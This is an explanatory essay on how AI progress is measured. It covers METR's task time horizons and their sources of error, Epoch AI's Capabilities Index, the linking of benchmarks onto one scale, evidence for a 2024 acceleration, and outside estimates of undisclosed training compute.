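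Kwa concedes part of this, writing that it is hard to build automatically marked tasks without overestimating performance on real work. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result. METR also needs automatic checking to run hundreds of tasks cheaply, so any task that it can mark this way is of a kind that companies can train on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the stronger claim that extrapolated horizons far exceed those that OpenAI and Google find in their own work.

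In November 2026 METR published results from an expanded suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*. On the January suite, METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, both much shorter than the original estimate of seven months.

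The new work also includes tasks that call for judgement and that no program can mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people at rating the arguments, and that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The designs are improving, though. METR's reviewers rated those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar must be fairly low, since the staff found none of the designs useful.

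These results support the critics' view that progress on automatically marked tasks overstates progress on the rest of research. They don't yet establish how fast the rest is progressing, because a few verbal grades from a small group of reviewers can't show whether ability doubled in four months or in twelve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted that benchmarks predict real usefulness, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work of this kind is needed.

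### How long the tasks take people

The method measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and those times vary a great deal. By comparing people who did the same task, Barry estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. Where METR had both an estimate and real times, he found that 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4. METR treats all these lengths as exact when it calculates its published intervals.

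Noise of this kind widens the uncertainty and can also inflate models' horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include an unusually large share whose length METR overestimated, because an overestimate can put a task in that group. A model that solves them then gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry's rough correction would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. As a simpler check, he counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

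METR's treatment of failed human attempts probably has the opposite effect, making horizons too short. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than that, but METR discards the attempt. Kwa defends this by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) put the failed attempts back in for *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The true correction is probably smaller if Kwa is right about why many of the attempts failed. Nobody knows whether it would cancel the effect of noise, since both corrections are uncertain.

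ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the full calculation, which widened the intervals for individual models by only 14%. The increase was small because the intervals were already wide and errors that are independent from task to task partly average out over 228 tasks. A shared error would matter far more, because people differ in speed. If everyone METR hired had been slower or faster than the intended expert by a typical amount, all the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

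### Why the trend can survive wrong levels

That combination follows from the arithmetic of exponential growth. Let $H$ be the horizon of the best models at time $t$, now measured in months, and let $T$ be the doubling time. Then

$$\log_2 H = a + \frac{t}{T}$$

where $a$ sets the level at the start. On a chart with a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope $1/T$. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $k$, every horizon is wrong by $k$ as well, and the line becomes

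$$\log_2 (kH) = (a + \log_2 k) + \frac{t}{T}$$

If every time horizon is off by the same factor $k$, the whole line moves up or down, but its slope, and so the doubling time $T$, stays the same. The date on which the line reaches any chosen length moves by $T \log_2 k$. With $k = 2.3$ and a doubling time of 3.6 months, midway between the 131 and 89 days that METR estimated for recent models, the date moves by $3.6 \times 1.20$, or 4.3 months. With the original doubling time of seven months, it would move by 8.4 months, so a given error in the level moves the date less when AI improves faster.

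METR's main defence, as Kwa wrote, is that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon. He said it makes little difference whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. He is right for estimating a growth rate, if the errors are about the same size for short tasks as for long ones.

Suppose instead that the error grows with the length of the task, so that one-hour tasks are correct but the true horizon is $H^{1.2}$ when $H$ is in hours. A measured 10 hours is then really 16, and a measured 100 hours is really 251. Taking logarithms gives

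$$\log_2 (H^{1.2}) = 1.2a + \frac{1.2\,t}{T}$$

so the true doubling time is $3.6/1.2 = 3.0$ months. Every tenfold rise in the horizon takes 10 months instead of 12, and the error in a forecast grows by another two months with each tenfold rise.

This could plausibly happen. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them sooner than its other recruits would have, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for the information needed. Errors in the opposite direction are possible too. METR had timed people on very few of its longest tasks, and Tom Cunningham, also of METR, warned that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

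Such an error matters less when an analyst uses a longer stretch of the trend. Kwa points out that task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two and got the shortest ones right, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, or 2.4 doublings. If the same twofold error affected only the later model, the true rise would be 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 70% longer. The long-run trend is therefore robust to such errors, while claims that progress sped up or slowed down over a year or so depend on task lengths that METR has mostly estimated.

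The derivation also assumes that the trend is a straight line. In February 2026, the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The models fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Even if a horizon is accurate, equal gains in it might not reflect equal gains in ability. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks, replacing this assumption with a spline, a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. They combined it with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from which questions each candidate answers correctly.

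They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's chart. On task families held out from fitting, both versions of their method were more accurate than METR-style curves on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates.

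This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. But METR's estimates since 2023 start with GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, so the early part of that trend crosses the flat stretch, where doubling the horizon required little extra ability. Nguyen and Fithian also found that direct estimates of ability, rescaled to fit, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers may therefore work better as a general index of ability on these tasks than as literal lengths of time.

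Their main warning is that the roughly even relation between human time and difficulty, which holds up to about a day of work, may not continue for longer tasks. Cotra gives a reason to expect a change, which is that longer projects are usually easier to divide between people. Debugging one fault is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts, and a year-long one nearly always does. METR already excludes the extreme case by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But if most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage far larger projects by splitting them up, and its horizon would rise sharply with little gain in underlying ability.

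Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because someone has to divide the project well, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring a long task by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give less weight to parts that can be done in parallel. This measure might track difficulty more closely, but timing whole teams would cost far more than timing individuals, and METR already struggled to time individuals on eight-hour tasks.

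## Putting different tests on one scale

METR published its enlarged task suite in January 2026, and by May it was too easy for the best model. Most benchmarks last somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimates that they usually saturate in one to three years, meaning that the best models succeed so often that the test no longer separates them. A chart of progress from 2021 to 2026 therefore has to combine several tests, and a switch from one test to another can look like a change in the models.

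In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out a method for putting different tests on one scale and used it to estimate how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability scale that it updates as new scores arrive. Anthropic uses an internal version of the ECI.

### Models and tests in the same units

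The ECI adapts item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each AI model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, in the same units, and the expected score depends on the gap between the two:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

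Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

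A steeper benchmark, meaning one whose scores rise faster with capability, separates models of similar capability more clearly but stays useful for less time because models score near its maximum sooner.

Nobody observes capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a program estimates them together by looking for values whose predicted scores match the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

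### How overlap carries the scale forward

Turning the formula round gives the gap between a model and a test from the model's score $s$:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose an old model has taken only an old test, a new model only a new test, and a third model both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. The old model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The third model scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 20 points above the old model, and 27% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty. The new model scores 73% on the new test, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty and 20 points above the third model. The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common.

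The comparison depends on the bridging model. If it scored 27% only because its maker had neglected image tasks, and a typical model of the same capability would have scored 40%, then the new test is 6 points easier than it seems, and every model placed on the scale through that test will be 6 points too high. Ho and colleagues found such quirks in real data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

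The slope matters just as much. If the new test's slope had been 0.2, the same scores would have put the new model 30 points ahead instead of 40. Estimating a new test's slope requires at least two bridging models, because the old test shows how far apart they are and the new test shows how much their scores differ. Using many bridging models partly cancels out their individual quirks, but not a weakness they all share. The newest benchmarks also have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

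One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. However, the method uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding any evidence.

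### What a score of 97% is worth

The steepness of the curve at a score of $s$ is $\alpha_b s(1-s)$, which is $0.25\alpha_b$ at 50% and $0.0291\alpha_b$ at 97%. Converting a score into a capability divides any small error in the score by this steepness, so the same score error produces a capability error about 8.6 times as large at 97% as at 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points corresponds to 0.8 ECI points for a model that scores 50% and 6.9 points for a model that scores 97%. The best models have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year, so the larger error equals about six months of progress.

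Chance errors grow less than this, because they are smaller near the top of the scale. For a test with $n$ independent questions, dividing the standard error of the score by the steepness of the curve gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}}{\alpha_b s(1-s)} = \frac{1}{\alpha_b\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

which is only 2.9 times as large at 97% as at 50%. The full factor of 8.6 applies to errors that stay the same size, such as the effect of a changed scaffold that adds 2 points wherever the model stands. A wrong answer key is worse still. If 3% of the questions reject every correct answer, 97% is the highest score a model can honestly earn, so the test gives no upper limit to its capability. The formula would still return a definite number.

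### What the Bayesian version changed

Ho and colleagues fitted their index by least squares, which finds the single set of values that minimises the squared gaps between predicted and real scores, and they added a penalty to discourage extreme values. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities instead of a single value. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. If the method's starting assumptions hold, the model's capability has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. An ordinary confidence interval can't be interpreted this way.

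The new method also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so scores from an erratic benchmark count for less. It treats this noise like chance error, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. That suits errors from the choice of questions, but errors from a faulty answer key don't shrink as models improve. The intervals for models that score near 100% on many benchmarks may therefore be too narrow.

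Epoch AI also tightened its entry rule. Previously, a model needed scores on at least four benchmarks. Now it needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough for a score to be informative. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range count too.

According to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page on the statistician who leads the index, the new version also allows direct comparisons between models. The program produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, and an analyst can count how often one model ranks above another. This is better than checking whether two intervals overlap, because an error in the difficulty of a benchmark that both models were tested on shifts both models' estimates in the same direction and barely affects their order.

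Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so those scores have no uncertainty on this scale. Any error in the estimated distance between these two anchors affects every other model's score instead. For example, a model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true distance between the anchors were 10% larger than the estimate, that model would belong at about 168. The effect is larger for models further from the anchors, and the frontier moves further from them every month.

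### How well the public record joins up

Statistical methods can join measurements from two tests only where the same models have scores on both. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data didn't connect well enough, and published an audit of the gaps instead. The audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed (their makers keep them on their own servers) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them).

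Predicting time horizons from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires both figures for the same models. Costa found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but only eight closed ones, none of them released in 2026. He found METR horizons for 26 closed systems and no open-weight ones. Only seven systems had both. Companies choose whether to disclose compute, so an analyst can't treat the missing figures as a random sample.

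The count of seven depends on which models Costa selected and on his use of METR's newer suite. Epoch AI has published a data file that pairs horizons from METR's original suite with compute estimates for 15 models, nine of them open-weight. But adding those models requires converting their horizons to the newer suite's scale, and Costa's second finding is that this conversion is uncertain.

He compared seven systems that METR had tested on both suites. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new horizons to old ones had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would not change the growth rate. Here, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without correction could see the doubling time fall from six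 months to five with no change in the models. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model produced the result. The calculation treats the old horizons as exact, though METR's own intervals for them are very wide.

Costa's other comparison shows how much the link between two tests can depend on the units. Six systems had taken both MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he expressed the scores as log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, as the ECI does, the slope was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that would mean the scores differ only by a constant. The slope was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with the logarithm of the percentages. MMLU-Pro has different questions, more demanding reasoning and different answer options, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

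With so few systems, both comparisons could reliably detect only large distortions. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only when the slope differed from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems in common for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. The near-perfect slope for MMLU is therefore weak evidence that the join is safe. Costa recommends choosing a panel of models across the whole range of ability and running all of them on both versions whenever a benchmark changes.

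Finally, he found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his database (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. That total matches two results for each METR system in the audit, its 50% and 80% horizons. Both horizons come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so the 52 results contain far less independent evidence than 52 separate measurements would. The database includes 16 sources, but its results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size.

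These percentages describe only Costa's sample. He picked systems that suited his planned analysis, and he lists four known systems that he left out. He also used only public evidence, so companies may have much fuller records. METR's 73% share is especially sensitive to what he counted, and would have fallen below 4% if he had added the 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues used. The dependence on METR is a problem for forecasts built on time horizons, but his figure doesn't show how much it affects other kinds of forecast.

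### A straight line or an exponential

The best ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line in recent years, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Both trends can hold for the same models because, as Ho and colleagues found, the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly in proportion to its capability score. Steady gains in the score therefore correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days, very close to the 131 days METR estimated for models released since 2023.

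People can still get opposite impressions from the two charts. Which impression is right depends on whether equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in capability, which is not guaranteed for either scale.

Hours have a natural zero and unit, but they measure human working time. On METR's corrected figures, the measured horizon rose from 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If every hour represented the same gain in capability, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Counting doublings instead avoids this absurd result, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal gain. That assumption conflicts with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

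Epoch AI argues that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It also says that the slope of a trend has no meaning in itself, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. However, the equal intervals come from the choice of a logistic curve, on which raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95% counts as the same gain in capability. Someone could relabel every capability with different numbers in the same order, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores.

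The data constrain that choice somewhat. One shape of curve has to fit dozens of benchmarks at different points on the scale, and a badly distorted scale should make some of the fits visibly lopsided. But most of the table is empty and the scores are noisy, so this check could miss a moderate distortion. Even a perfect fit would show only that the intervals describe the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, not that they also describe gains in usefulness or intelligence.

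Some claims don't depend on the intervals at all:

| Claim | Holds if the scale is shifted or stretched evenly? | Holds if the scale is bent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight models reach the closed models' level 6 to 7 months later | Yes | Yes |
| The trend is a straight line | Yes | No |
| Progress became 1.85 times as fast | Yes | No |
| The best models gain 14 points a year | Only if the size of a point stays the same | No |

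The lag in the second row is Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capabilities in October 2026. It doesn't depend on how the scores are spaced, because the analyst only has to find when one group of models reached the score that another group had already reached. The lag is measured in months, which, unlike the scores, have natural intervals.

Changing the units of an index doesn't change how it ranks models, but changing the mix of tests can. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A buyer who wants a programming model should therefore rank the two differently from one who wants a general model.

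### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The most prominent claim about a change of pace is that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, and the score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

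Two standard measures, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, favoured the two lines over a single one. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two lines scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change were much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so "between 30% and 210% faster" describes the evidence better than "90% faster". The 90% interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

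The individual records suggest that the slow first line averages a period of fast progress with a long pause after GPT-4. From December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the best score rose from 109 to 126, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it rose by 1.5 points. From April 2024 to November 2025 it rose by about 17 points a year. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions change little without the models from before 2023, but this is to be expected, because removing them leaves mainly the pause to compare with the later growth.

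The early scores are too uncertain to settle the question. GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 115 to 133, about as wide as the rise in scores between December 2021 and April 2024. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. As Epoch AI describes it, the resampling also treats each model's score as exact, so the interval for the ratio is probably too narrow.

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated histories in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On real data they found a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. A detector with that many false alarms is useful for deciding what to investigate, as they note, but its results need support from other evidence.

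Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted later data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine a growth rate.

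The jump may also explain why the earlier analysis dated the break before the first reasoning models. OpenAI released those models in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break and slightly after the end of its interval. The analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could account for a sudden jump only by starting the steeper line early. By September 2026, Epoch AI was dating the faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models and estimated it at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

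Of the four measures, only WeirdML was best fit by a single straight line. It gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that companies have trained reasoning models to do. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

The speed-up could still be due to an uneven scale. The best ECI score at the breakpoint was about 127. If each point above 127 stood for 0.54 times as much capability as a point below it, the speed-up would disappear and every model would keep its rank. The scale could be uneven in this way if the tests that separate strong models require different skills from those that separate weaker ones. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the three measures that accelerated are mostly about mathematics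 and programming. Companies have targeted both fields, in which a program can easily check the answers. Agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up than it would be if they covered unrelated kinds of work.

METR's data can be used to show that AI progress sped up without a scale of general capability. Epoch AI found that time horizons, the lengths of software tasks that models can complete, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, so they took less time to double. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, so this finding doesn't depend on the choice of units for intelligence, though it would be wrong if METR had mistimed the long tasks.

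## Estimating the computing power that companies do not disclose

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better training methods. Forecasters need to know how much each contributes, because more computing power requires money, chips and electricity, while better methods require research. To separate the two contributions, an analyst needs to know each model's training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Most makers of leading closed models don't publish this number, and Costa found estimates for only eight of 27 closed systems. Outsiders therefore estimate it from what they can find out or guess.

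### Two formulas

One formula uses the size of the model and the amount of training text:

$$F \approx 6ND$$

Here $F$ is the training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. To predict a token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these $N$ counts only the active ones.

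The other formula uses the hardware:

$$F = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can do. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation:

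$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 5.4 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The first formula gives the same total for a model with 300 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. This agreement supports the estimate only if the analyst has separate evidence for the two sets of inputs and did not choose the number of parameters to fit the number of chips.

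### Independent errors and shared ones

Suppose the analyst could be wrong by a factor of 2 about the number of chips, 1.5 about the number of days and 1.3 about utilisation. Because the formula multiplies these quantities, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, their squares add, as variances do:

$$\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 1.3)^2} \approx 0.84, \qquad e^{0.84} \approx 2.3$$

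The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of about 2.3 either way, giving a range from $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Most of this uncertainty comes from the chips. Even if the analyst knew the days and the utilisation exactly, the factor would still be 2. If all three errors were in the same direction, the factor would be $2 \times 1.5 \times 1.3$, or 3.9.

Independent errors also partly cancel across models. If an analyst estimates ten models, each with an independent error factor of 2.3, the average on a logarithmic scale is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.3. An error shared by all the estimates doesn't cancel. For example, chips such as Nvidia's H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If the analyst assumes that companies trained all ten models in 8-bit when they used 16-bit, all ten estimates will be about twice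 as high as they should be. Adding more models wouldn't help, and other analysts who make the same assumption will seem to confirm the result.

It is also risky to assume that the next model will follow the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

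### What counts as training

Even an analyst with full access to a company's records would have to decide which computation to count. Epoch AI counts the computation used in pretraining and in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. It leaves out the computation other models use to generate training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 equalled about 25% of the pretraining computation.

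It also leaves out the compute used for the larger model in distillation, a method in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training would suggest a 33-fold reduction in compute, even though the student couldn't have existed without the teacher.

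When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, so post-training added little. But in 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. An estimate that covers only pretraining could therefore be nearly right for a 2023 model but much too low for a recent one.

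### What the companies' corrections revealed

In early 2025 a commentator classed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a $10^{26}$ FLOP model, a level that some rules use as a threshold. Anthropic told the commentator that it was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a rough check, if a chip like the one in the example costs $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 35% utilisation. At the same rates, $10^{26}$ FLOP would have cost about $160 million.

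A much broader correction came in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, so a narrow definition of training doesn't explain why the estimates were higher.

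Kaplan gave an upper limit for most of the models but didn't say which ones or how far below it they were. His largest models may well have exceeded it. But if outside estimates had only independent, unbiased errors, about half would have been too low, so estimates that are typically too high suggest a shared mistake.

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates, worked out where his own might have gone wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. If the true figure was a quarter of that, he now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

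These two modest changes compound. Nesov assumes that a larger model is trained on proportionally more text, so the total computing power rises with the square of the number of parameters. Cutting the parameters by 31% halves the total, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. A range extending a factor of 2.3 either side of his original guess would have reached down only to $1.3 \times 10^{26}$, still above Kaplan's limit.

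Nesov also changed two assumptions about hardware. He now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit precision, and that its chips reach about 40% of their potential when serving customers, rather than the 60 to 70% he had assumed. The second assumption matters because he infers a model's size partly from what it must cost to run. An analyst could apply either assumption to every company's models, and if it were wrong, all the estimates would be wrong together.

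### Efficiency is what remains

Errors in training compute carry over into estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. Analysts have no direct way to observe it across the industry. They start with effective compute, which is the compute that older methods would have needed to produce the same capability, and divide it by the actual training compute:

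$$\text{growth in efficiency} = \frac{\text{growth in effective compute}}{\text{growth in training compute}}$$

If effective compute grew 30-fold in a year and training compute grew 5-fold, efficiency grew 6-fold. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold, efficiency grew 12-fold. An analyst who overestimates the growth in training compute therefore underestimates the contribution of better methods.

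Overestimating training compute would inflate these growth rates only if the overestimate grew over time, because a constant factor cancels out. For true growth of 2.5-fold a year to be measured as 5-fold, the overestimate would have to double every year, reaching a factor of eight by 2026 if the 2023 figures were correct. If it instead reached a factor of four by 2026, measured growth of 5-fold a year would really be 3.1-fold, and the efficiency gain would be 9.5-fold instead of 6-fold.

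The overestimate has probably been growing, though Kaplan's disclosure doesn't establish this. Companies once published enough to calculate training compute directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, while analysts of recent closed models have had to guess. But the 2025 correction shows that at least one person was already overestimating the training compute of Claude models then. If the error has grown, methods have improved faster than the published rates imply. That would fit Kaplan's view that better algorithms have recently contributed more to the growth in capabilities than extra compute has.

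### How fast are methods improving?

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who combined the capability scores behind the ECI with training compute. They assume that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $F_m$ is its training compute. The slope $k$ sets how much capability extra compute buys, and $b_m$ represents the quality of the training methods.

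To estimate $k$, they needed models that differed in compute but shared methods and data. They found three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each, and the average $k$ was 0.168. They then subtracted $k \ln F_m$ from the capability of each leading model, leaving out distilled models because of their hidden teacher models. The remainder, $b_m$, rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

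The best capability score rose by 0.55 a year on the paper's scale. With the same slope of 0.168, that means effective compute grew about 26-fold a year ($e^{0.55/0.168}$). Dividing by the 6-fold efficiency gain leaves growth of roughly 4.5-fold a year in training compute. If training compute had really grown by half that factor, the efficiency gain would be about 12-fold, as in the simplified example.

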